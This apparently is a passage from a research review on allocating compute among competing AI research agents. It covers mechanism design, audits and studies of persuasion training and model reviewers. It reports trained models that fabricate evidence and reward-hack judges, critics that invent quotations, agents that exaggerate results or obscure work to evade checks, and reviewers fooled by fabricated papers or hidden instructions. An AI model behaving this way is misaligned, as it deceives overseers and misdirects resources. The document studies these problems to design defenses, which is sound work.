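The lie works only if the liar trades last. If the market stayed open, another informed trader could raise A's price back to 0.70, get it funded and earn 0.0225. But the first trader could then push the price down again. *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) still describes market-driven decisions as a hard problem and cites this manipulation as an example.

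### Funding every line with some probability

Chen and colleagues fix the incentive by having the allocator choose at random which line to fund. Every line must have some chance of being funded, though the best-priced line can have by far the largest chance. The allocator then divides the traders' payoffs on the chosen line by the probability of choosing it.

If line $j$ has probability $\phi_j$ and a trader's change to its price is worth $g_j$, the trader's average payoff is

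$$\sum_j \phi_j\,\frac{g_j}{\phi_j}=\sum_j g_j$$

The probabilities cancel, so the trader gains nothing by changing which line is likely to win.

| Trader's choice | Final prices | Payoff if the highest price wins | Average payoff with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A 0.70, B 0.60 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Talks A down | A 0.55, B 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.1375 |

With the repair, the false price for A costs the trader $0.15^2 = 0.0225$.

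The drawback is that the lab must sometimes fund a line it expects to be worse. If it funds the best-priced line 95% of the time and the other line 5% of the time, the average chance of success after honest trading falls only from 0.70 to 0.695. But with ten lines and a 5% minimum chance for each, the lab would fund one of the nine weaker lines 45% of the time.

A lower minimum wastes less compute but makes the payoffs more erratic. If line B has a 5% chance of being funded, the honest trader gets nothing 95% of the time. When the allocator funds B, the trader receives 9.6 if it succeeds and owes 6.4 if it fails. The average payoff is still 0.16, but the standard deviation is about twelve times that average.

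*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) deals with the debts by having traders buy contracts in advance. If a line has a 5% chance of being funded, a winning contract on it pays $20 instead of $1, but pays nothing if the allocator funds another line. The average payoff is the same as before, and traders can't lose more than they paid. They don't need to know the exact probabilities, but they must trust that every line has a real chance of being funded. If a lab secretly redrew whenever a weak line came up, the original incentive to lie would return.

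The repair also assumes that traders don't care which line gets funded, but competing research agents do. Suppose line B's own agent is the last trader. It can win with the smallest loss by setting both prices near 0.65, with B slightly ahead. This lowers its forecasting payoff by $0.05^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.005$ and raises B's chance of funding from 5% to 95%. If the compute is worth $V$ to the agent, it gains $0.9V$ by lying. To deter this, the lab would have to multiply all forecasting payoffs by $180V$. It would then pay about $29V$ for the honest correction to B, far more than the compute is worth to the agent.

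*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (Monroe and Waggoner, 2024) studies forecasters who also have a stake in the decision. Its mechanism combines inverse-probability payments with a voting stage in which the chance of selection rises smoothly with support, so a small lie has only a small effect. Forecasts come arbitrarily close to honest if the forecasting rewards are large enough compared with each participant's stake. A handful of agents competing for one cluster have large stakes, so smaller rewards would be enough if the forecasts came from agents with no project under consideration.

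The same payment rule works when the scarce resource is checking. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency, to forecast which of about 3,000 findings in social and behavioral science would replicate. The project had money to test only about 250. If forecasters could guess which findings would be tested, they might ignore the rest, and if market prices influenced the choice, they might manipulate the prices. The team's solution was to give every finding some chance of being tested. If that chance is 5%, for example, the market multiplies payoffs on the tested findings by 20 and pays nothing on the others.

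A lab could settle forecasts by rerunning finished experiments chosen at random, with doubtful results more likely to be chosen. These checks avoid the main drawback of random funding, because the lab never has to give a weak line of research a full grant. But they can only settle forecasts about work that agents have already done.

### Scoring forecasts against a proxy

The allocator could always fund the best line of research if the forecasters' pay didn't depend on how that line turned out. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) achieves this by paying agents to predict evidence that the allocator already holds. For example, a lab might run a private pilot, score the agents on how well they forecast its result, and then use both the forecasts and the pilot to choose a line.

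If the lab has no evidence of its own, it can recruit one agent as an adviser, reward it with a share of the funded project's returns, and score the others on how well they predict the adviser's evidence. Or it can take evidence from two agents and reward them for agreeing, with a correction for agents that always give the same answer. Both methods fail if the agents involved collude.

A noisy proxy weakens the incentive. In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, each piece of evidence points to the correct answer two thirds of the time. If a pilot is that reliable, a forecaster who raises line B's estimated chance of success from 0.20 to 0.60 should raise the forecast for its pilot only from 0.40 to 0.53. The correction then earns about 0.018, a ninth of the original 0.16.

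If the error rates are known, the score can correct for them. Liu and colleagues used such a method because replications took about a year and they wanted to award prizes every month. Let $e_0$ be the chance that the proxy passes a false claim, and $e_1$ the chance that it fails a true one. When the proxy passes a claim, the forecaster's score is

$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(p,1)-e_1\,S(p,0)}{1-e_0-e_1}$$

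There is a matching formula for a fail. On average, the result equals the score that the forecaster would have received from the truth.

This correction fails if agents can influence the errors. If the proxy is a model reviewer's verdict, agents earn money by predicting what will persuade the reviewer. An agent that learns to fool the reviewer also raises $e_0$ above the value used in the formula.

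### Checking claims before funding them

Ben-Porath and colleagues consider an allocator, here the lab, that cannot exchange payments with the agents. Each agent knows how much the lab would gain by funding it, and wants the grant whatever that value is. The lab can pay for a check that reveals an agent's true value. If the lab believed whatever the agents reported, they would all claim the maximum, but checking the highest claim every time would be expensive.

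Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that the best rule favors one agent:

1. The lab names a favored agent and a threshold before anyone reports.
2. Every agent reports its value, and the lab subtracts the cost of checking that agent.
3. If all the other agents are below the threshold, the favored agent gets the grant without a check.
4. If any of the others is above it, the lab checks whichever agent has the highest figure, including the favored one, and funds it if the claim is true.

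No agent gains by lying, because every agent except the favored one must be checked before it can win. The favored agent can win without a check only when its rivals are below the threshold, and in that case its own report doesn't affect the outcome.

To set the threshold, the lab compares the favored agent's average value with what it could expect from checking. For a favored agent with value $t$ and checking cost $c$, it finds the number $t^*$ that satisfies

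$$E[t]=E[\max(t,t^*)]-c$$

and sets the threshold at $t^*-c$.

Suppose two agents have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and a check costs 8. Then $t^*$ is 40, so the lab runs a check only if the other agent claims more than 40. On average, the rule yields 60.8 after subtracting the cost of checks. Always checking the higher claim would yield 58.7, and choosing without any checks would yield 50.

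The lab should favor an agent that is hard to check, has a high expected value, or has a fairly certain value. Favoring agents that are hard to check could backfire, because the model assumes that an agent can't change how hard it is to check. A research agent could write tangled code or design an experiment that is hard to rerun, and so become the one that the lab funds without checking.

The model's other assumptions also fit research poorly. It requires that agents know their own value, which Kanke's results make doubtful, and that a check reveals this value perfectly. For an untried idea, a perfect check may require running the whole experiment. In the example above, the lab would never check anyone if a check cost more than 50.

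### How many claims to audit

An allocator can also fund first and audit later, with a penalty for exaggeration. Suppose an exaggerated claim gains an agent 10, and detection cancels the gain and costs it another 40. If the lab audits one claim in five, the agent keeps 10 four times out of five and loses 40 the fifth time, so its average gain is zero. More generally, if exaggeration gains $g$ and the penalty is $L$, the lab must audit at least a fraction

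$$\frac{g}{g+L}$$

of the claims.

For the ten-week project on neural network design, auditing one job in five would mean about 30 reruns and 480 extra GPU-hours. If an audit caught only half of all exaggerations, the lab would need to audit two claims in five.

Audits can also reject honest work, for example when a real effect doesn't show up in a rerun. If one honest claim in ten would fail an audit, honest agents are sometimes penalized too, and the lab must audit about 22% of claims to keep honesty the better choice. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, also find that noisy checks make it much harder to get agents to report their own performance truthfully. They use scoring rules to design methods that still work, though these may not be optimal.

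### Agents with nothing to lose

The audit calculation depends on the penalty of 40. A human researcher can lose a reputation or future grants, but an operator can discard a research agent after a failed audit and start another under a new name. If the agent also has no deposit, $L$ is zero and the lab has to audit every claim. A deposit of 40 would bring the audit rate back to one in five, provided that it comes from someone who cares about losing the money.

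Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, find the best allocation rule when the lab checks the winner afterwards and can impose only a limited penalty. With many agents, the best rule shortlists every agent that claims a value above a threshold, adds a fraction of those below it, and draws the winner at random from the shortlist.

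Shortlisting some honest weak agents reduces their reason to lie. Suppose the penalty can take back 60% of the value of winning. A weak agent that lies to get onto the shortlist then keeps 40% of that value if it wins. If the lab shortlists honest weak agents 40% of the time, they do equally well by telling the truth. With no penalty, the lab would have to shortlist every weak agent, and the rule would become a plain lottery.

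An operator can also use disposable agents to drain a forecast market. Suppose a forecast starts at 50% and the lab uses the quadratic market scoring rule. The operator has one agent raise the forecast to 100% and a second lower it to 0%. If the project succeeds, the first agent earns 0.25 and the second owes 1. If it fails, the second earns 1 and the first owes 0.75. By abandoning whichever agent is in debt, the operator always makes a profit, and the lab learns nothing. Requiring agents to pay for contracts in advance prevents this, but it also excludes any agent without a budget.

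When one lab runs all the agents, it also supplies their budgets, so a fine only moves credits between its own accounts. Penalties then matter only if they change which agents the lab keeps running or how it trains them. Wang and Pfeiffer simulated training with simple learning programs that adjusted their forecasts according to their scores. The results suggest that such training can bring a group's decisions close to those of an ideal reasoner with all the agents' information.

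## Experiments: what models learn when they are rewarded for convincing

A lab that trains its research agents to win compute rewards them for convincing the allocator. Researchers have tested similar rewards with jurors, shoppers and voters in the allocator's place. The trained models became more persuasive and, in most cases, less truthful. The results are better when a second model argues the other side.

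### A prosecutor rewarded for the juror's belief

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a game built from 1,221 criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of the evidence and an instruction to be honest. Another plays the juror, who never sees the list and estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty after each of three rounds.

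The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as prosecutors. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The score here was the increase in the probability of guilt that the juror assigned, plus a small bonus for correct formatting, regardless of whether the prosecutor's claims were true.

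The researchers tested the prosecutors on 100 new cases with a stubborn juror that began with a 10% probability of guilt. Before training, the smaller prosecutor raised this probability by 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After training, both raised it by 86, out of a possible 90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, a trained prosecutor cited a "public-house surveillance video", although the latest trial in the collection took place in 1913.

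Stubborn jurors led to more fabrication than neutral ones, which began at 50%. The smaller prosecutor fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against a stubborn one. This suggests that skepticism alone won't protect an allocator. If it demands more convincing but can't check the claims, agents have more reason to invent them.

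Across 8,800 games, the juror's beliefs shifted more when the prosecutor used logical argument, but also when it invented or distorted evidence or told the juror what to believe. The score gave the prosecutor no reason to prefer honest methods.

Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues collected invented claims from different stages of training and asked the prosecutors whether each one was true of the case. As training went on, the prosecutors accepted more of these claims as true, even though the claims invented late in training were easier to spot. The prosecutors also made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial. A lab therefore can't rely on asking an agent whether its report is accurate, even if the agent answers sincerely.

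The juror in these experiments was in one respect easy to persuade, because the instructions for the neutral version said that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. The prosecutors were also small models by current standards, although a model with 14 billion parameters behaved similarly.

### Penalties worked better than instructions

Giving the prosecutors a list of acceptable and unacceptable strategies had a small effect. Training them first on honest example arguments had a larger effect, cutting the number of unacceptable strategies per game by up to 45%. Both effects faded once the models trained on the juror's belief. In their private reasoning, the prosecutors correctly identified the strategies the rules prohibited, but they still used them in their arguments.

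A penalty had a more lasting effect. Another model checked each game for 11 kinds of unacceptable strategy, and the researchers deducted 0.3 from the score for each kind it found. A prosecutor therefore gained from fabrication only if it moved the juror by more than 30 percentage points. Combined with the list of strategies and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini, the penalty reduced unacceptable strategies by 72.1% in the smaller model and 60.5% in the larger one.

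The drawback was a smaller gain in persuasiveness. The prosecutors' effect on the juror grew by 31.0% and 48.5% during training, compared with about 76% and 132% when only belief was rewarded, though the starting points differed somewhat.

The penalty did more to stop coercion, such as dictating the juror's verdict, than to stop distortion and invention. This may be because it counted kinds of strategy rather than individual claims, so a prosecutor that had invented one piece of evidence could invent five more with no added penalty. A lab that penalizes its agents for false reports should probably penalize each unsupported claim.

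Teaching the prosecutors to recognize fabrication made them almost perfect at spotting invented claims, but they still used unacceptable strategies about as often as before.

The penalty depends on an accurate check. Human annotators reviewed the checking model's verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. But the Old Bailey cases come with a complete list of evidence, which makes invented evidence easy to identify. A lab has an equivalent list only if it keeps a record of every run that an agent could cite.

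### Shoppers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about news events. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who each saw two messages and picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages. In the version of the training shown below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

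| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

For sales, "deceptive" means misrepresenting the product, and for the other tasks it means containing disinformation. For sales and elections, the paper's abstract combines gains and harms from different training runs, while each row here comes from a single run. Deception rose in five of the six rows, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

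But deception explains little of the models' success. The Llama model's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 percentage points, while misrepresentation rose by 0.3 points. Even if every additional misrepresentation had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. The rest must have come from something else, such as livelier writing or exaggeration too mild to count as misrepresentation in the check.

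The study's main weakness is its simulated audience. El and Zou tested one of the six results on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as the simulated figure.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in a much larger study, with 76,977 human participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

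The truth is somewhat more persuasive than falsehood, but mainly to people who already know it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models argued for either the true or the false answer to a question. True and false answers were equally persuasive to people who were unsure, while false answers were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth. An allocator judging new research is usually unsure, so this advantage would probably not help it much.

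### The same pressure with an opponent

El and Zou's models competed but could not point out each other's errors. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. Some research systems also use this format to rank hypotheses.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not. They compared this with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

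| What the judge had | Model judge's accuracy | Human judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judge more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. In debates, persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. All the models are now old, but the contrast is useful because both settings used the same optimization method.

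Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared persuasion and truth as goals in a similar kind of debate. They left the models unchanged and evolved the instructions for debating. In each generation, they discarded the lower-ranked half of the instructions and had a model write variations on the rest. Debaters in one population competed to win, while pairs of debaters in the other worked together to lead the judge to the right answer.

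After 20 generations, the gap between accuracy on the training questions and accuracy on new ones was up to 13.94% smaller for instructions selected for persuasion than for those selected for truth. The persuasion instructions also did at least as well on the new questions. Some training sets had as few as three questions, though, which makes overfitting likely. Instructions based on rational argument led for most of one run, but a family labeled "Deception" overtook them in the last two generations. It isn't clear that persuasion would have kept its advantage if selection had continued.

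### Training a model against a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested much longer optimization. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

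With the judge alone, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read each solution and received as its reward the share of votes against that solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The added stability is probably more important than the higher peak, because a lab that can't measure the truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

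The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. In early tests it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to between 50 and 150 words. It often conceded at the start of training but rarely by the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead players to manipulate the judge unless something restricts them.

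The critic fabricated quotations from the solution when the judge could not reason before answering, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness, but the solver's replies became more aggressive, with bold type, capital letters and accusations.

The solver learned to manipulate the judge faster when the judge picked the better of two solutions than when it assessed them one at a time. An allocator that ranks proposals in pairs could face the same problem if agents train on its decisions. The solver's reward also carried over to new problems better when it came from the judge than from the correct answers. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skill is more specific to each one. Good generalization can therefore mean that a model has learned a way to exploit the judge on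 many questions.

The evidence is mixed on whether the critic needs training too. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many answers and favoring those the judge scored highest. On coding problems, this made the chosen answers less accurate when the judge worked alone. Adding an ordinary critic prevented the decline, and optimizing that critic made little further difference. In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, by contrast, a critic that did not train alongside the solver did not improve results. A fixed critic may be enough when the solver picks from a few dozen answers, but not when it has a whole training run to learn the critic's weaknesses. Arcadia's main experiments used only 28 questions.

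### When a critic helps the judge

A critic is useful only if it has information that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed and criticized answers, and the weaker one judged them. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' critic, this one could agree with the answer.

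Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five critic-judge pairs and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarized what it had read. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) later found that the same three pairs also improved in mathematics.

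Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rejections of right answers hardly changed. This matters for an allocator because accepting a wrong claim sends compute to the wrong line of research. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

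People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most people. About half of the participants began with a mistaken belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. After talking to a single advocate, their accuracy was about 50%.

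Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others showed no clear change when the researchers gave them no prior belief.

Having several copies of one model discuss the debate did not help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone held the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone held the wrong answer switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges gave up the right answer less often (18.7%) than they gave up the wrong answer for the right one (25.8%). An allocator that uses a panel of model reviewers should therefore mix models or have the reviewers vote without discussion.

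### An opponent and something to check

The experiments that optimized persuasion differ in whether anyone argued back and in what the judge could verify:

| Experiment | Did anyone argue back? | What could the judge check? | Effect of optimizing persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | No | Nothing | Much more fabrication |
| El and Zou | No, only a rival message | Nothing | More deception in most cases |
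| Khan and colleagues, one adviser | No | Quotations | Less accurate judge |
| Khan and colleagues, debate | Yes | Quotations | More accurate judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, judge alone | No | The whole solution | Accuracy rose, then fell |
| Kenton and colleagues, with critic | Yes | The whole solution | Accuracy rose and held for longer |

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, a program marked each quotation as verified only if it matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only verified quotations. The single adviser's quotations were checked in the same way, but a more persuasive adviser still made the judge less accurate. An adviser can mislead with genuine quotations by leaving out those that contradict its answer, and an opponent who has read the same story can supply the missing ones.

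Adding an opponent isn't enough either if the judge accepts whatever the opponent says. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge could have compared the critic's invented quotations with the solution in front of it. In Elasky and colleagues' unsuccessful pairs, the judge also had the full problem and answer, but it checked less once a critic was added.

For research agents, an informed opponent would need access to the other agent's code, logs and failed runs, because a report can leave out what a critic needs. In place of the quotation checker, a simple program could confirm that every number in a report appears in the logs. Rival agents would be motivated to find flaws, but they would also gain from rejecting good work. A critic with no project of its own, scored on whether its verdict matches a later rerun, would have less reason to reject good work.

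Debate offers less protection against misleading arguments when nobody has tried the proposal. The critic can attack the reasoning or cite earlier experiments, but neither side can quote a result from the proposed work itself. The debate experiments also used questions with known answers, but there is no known answer to whether a line of research deserves 1,000 GPU-hours. Kenton and colleagues warn that persuasive but unsound arguments may be much harder to detect on questions like this.

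## Experiments: how well model reviewers separate sound work from convincing work

Unlike the debate experiments, most tests of model reviewers have no known answers to check against, so they use a substitute, such as the scores human reviewers gave the same papers. The few that use known answers or fabricated papers are more informative.

### Scores, comparisons and Elo ratings

The simplest model reviewer reads one proposal at a time and scores it, for example from 1 to 10. This takes one reading per proposal, but the reviewer has to apply the same standard to all of them.

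Pairwise comparison avoids that problem by asking only which of two proposals is better. However, 100 proposals make 4,950 pairs. An Elo tournament, a method from chess, can rank the proposals using a fraction of those pairs. Each proposal has a rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. If proposals A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

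After the match, A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $K$ controls how fast ratings move.

Google's Co-Scientist, a system of Gemini models that proposes scientific hypotheses, runs such a tournament. It starts every new hypothesis at a rating of 1200 (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). Suppose a new hypothesis meets one rated 1300, and $K$ is 32, the value in *SciNav* (2026), which ranks computer programs the same way. The new hypothesis has an expected score of 0.36. If it wins, it gains $32 \times 0.64 = 20.5$ points and rises to 1220.5, while its opponent falls to 1279.5. If it loses, it drops by only 11.5 points, because a loss was the expected result.

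A rating records how often the judge prefers a hypothesis, for whatever reason. Suppose two hypotheses are equally good, but the judge picks the better-written one 64% of the time. The better-written hypothesis will settle about 100 points above the other, and more matches will only measure that gap more precisely. Elo also puts all hypotheses in a single order, so, as *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) points out, it can't represent a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

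### How Co-Scientist uses its ratings

In Co-Scientist, a hypothesis that wins early gets more of the system's compute. New and top-ranked hypotheses have priority for matches. The judge compares two top-ranked hypotheses by simulating a scientific debate over several turns, while lower-ranked ones get a single quick comparison. Another agent refines the top-ranked hypotheses. Each refined version enters the tournament as a new hypothesis and has to win its own matches, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.

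The system also summarizes which arguments tend to win and lose, and adds the summary to the other agents' instructions. This helps if the judge rewards sound ideas, but if it rewards polish, the agents learn to produce more of it, even without reinforcement learning. In Gottweis and colleagues' design, the agent that writes hypotheses uses this feedback selectively to avoid overfitting to the critiques.

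Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the system's hypotheses rose steadily as it used more compute. This is weak evidence of better science, because the same kind of model wrote and judged the hypotheses, and ratings would also rise if the hypotheses were only becoming more persuasive.

A better test used GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Gottweis and colleagues gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal, grouped its answers by rating, and checked them against the answer key. Higher-rated answers were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right on 78.4% of the questions. So the ratings track correctness, at least on questions whose answers experts already know.

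Co-Scientist's written reviews did worse on a test closer to research than they did on GPQA. The researchers built the test from 200 recent biology papers, and the system had to rediscover each paper's hypothesis. They measured the reviews by AUC, the chance that a correct idea gets a higher score than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The reviews achieved 0.521, or 0.597 when the reviewer also had the summary of past debates. On GPQA the figures were 0.629 and 0.634.

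In a blind test, biomedical experts ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and with 11 goals the difference could easily be chance. All these results come from Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, which are far behind current models.

### Agreement with human reviewers

Model reviewers agree with human reviewers about as well as humans agree with each other, according to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). The paper's Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66% on papers from after its training data ended, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the model would accept and the share of rejected papers that it would reject.

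For an allocator, 66% is a modest improvement on chance. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals deserve funding, and a reviewer correctly judges 66% of the good ones and 66% of the bad ones. It would approve about 7 good proposals and 31 bad ones, so only 18% of what it approves would deserve the compute. This calculation also assumes the human verdicts were correct, but human panels have reliability problems too.

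*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) acknowledges that paper quality has no gold standard. It uses publication, citations and review scores as stand-ins and checks whether model reviewers make more critical comments on the weaker papers. GPT-5.5 was best at detecting the difference.

The errors are partly systematic. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026), 12 models reviewed 898 papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Most models gave higher scores than the human reviewers had, especially to weak papers. On the ICLR 2025 papers, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.81 points above the humans on a 10-point scale, while GPT-5.4 averaged 0.54 below them. If a lab split its proposals at random between these two reviewers, those sent to Llama would score about 2.35 points higher on average.

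The gaps were also often larger for causal reasoning and machine learning systems than for reinforcement learning and AI safety. An allocator that compares lines of research across fields could therefore favor a whole field by mistake. Most of the models also expressed more confidence than the human reviewers, including some that gave lower scores.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference with AI agents as lead authors and reviewers, tested model reviewers on papers written by agents. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports how three models each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4's 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.23. The correlation between two reviewers' scores averaged 0.48, so the models also disagreed about which papers were better.

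Human experts then reviewed the 79 papers with the highest average scores, without seeing the models' reviews. GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini's review described one paper as groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or reported only the good results. The organizers accepted 48 of the 79. Nobody checked the papers the models had ranked lower, so the conference's results don't show how much good work the models missed.

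### Preference for model-written papers

Even when a lab's research agents all write their own proposals, a general preference for model-written text is a problem if the text also hides weak evidence, or if some agents write in the preferred style more than others.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, collected 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had DeepSeek models write a matching paper for each, on the same keywords. The agent ran no experiments. It predicted its results, with the improvements capped at the size of those in the matching human paper. Three models then reviewed both sets:

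| Reviewer | Average score, human papers | Average score, model papers | Human paper wins | Model paper wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

All three reviewers preferred papers reporting experiments that had never been run to papers written by humans. ICLR had accepted 41% of the human papers, well above its usual rate, so they weren't an especially weak set.

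People disagreed with the model reviewers. Thirteen annotators with graduate training in computer science compared 15 of the pairs without knowing which paper was the model's. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments and the model's paper in 10. But these were the pairs in which the model reviewers had most favored the model's paper, so the disagreement is probably smaller in the other pairs.

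Rewriting also raised scores when the reported results stayed the same. The average score of human-written papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a model rewrote 40% of the text. Some of that increase may be a legitimate reward for clarity, but the rest is due to persuasiveness.

Li, Gu and colleagues also found that the model reviewers scored papers about failures and risks 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than papers on new methods that human reviewers had given the same score. An allocator with this bias would give too little compute to the agents that look for flaws in other agents' work.

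Fabricated papers are the hardest test. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *BadScientist* that a panel of three OpenAI models accepted up to 82.0% of papers with no real experiments behind them. Models asked to look for fabrication were barely more accurate than chance. Hidden instructions in a submission can also sway model reviewers.

Agents can produce unsound work even without a malicious operator. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a benchmark that put agents in research-integrity dilemmas, where 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed output. The paper also notes that some reviewers raise integrity concerns and still give a score high enough for acceptance. An allocator that uses only the score would miss those concerns.

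### Model grades and known answers

Despite these weaknesses, developers often use model reviewers to show that their research agents work. *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026) describes one such comparison, in which models graded 60 papers from four research systems on structure, citations, novelty and rigor.

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that takes the problem from a published paper and tries to beat the paper's method. The system ranks its ideas by a model's estimate of their novelty and tests the top ones on part of a benchmark. Ideas that beat the existing method are then tested on the full benchmark. The system improved on 86 of 107 published methods, by 25.2% on average. These figures come from experiments, so they are stronger evidence than a reviewer's opinion. But part of the gain may be luck, because the system can try many ideas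 on the same benchmark and keep the best one.

The evidence for the papers' quality is weaker. Inside ScientistTwo, a model reviews each draft, another runs extra experiments to answer the criticism, and a third decides whether the paper meets the standard of a top conference. If it doesn't, the cycle repeats. Model reviewers then grade the finished papers. One of them, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, gave them a higher average score than it gave accepted papers from ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025.

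Revising a paper to satisfy one model reviewer could raise its score with others without improving the science as much. When Li, Gu and colleagues had a model revise low-scoring papers in response to reviews, all three reviewers' scores rose, by 0.26 to 0.43 points. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because the researchers had picked papers with low scores. In a sample of these revisions, human annotators found that the model had dealt with only 81 of the 174 criticisms that a rewrite could have addressed. The extra experiments in ScientistTwo should make its revisions more substantial than these, but its final grades could reflect better experiments, better presentation or both.

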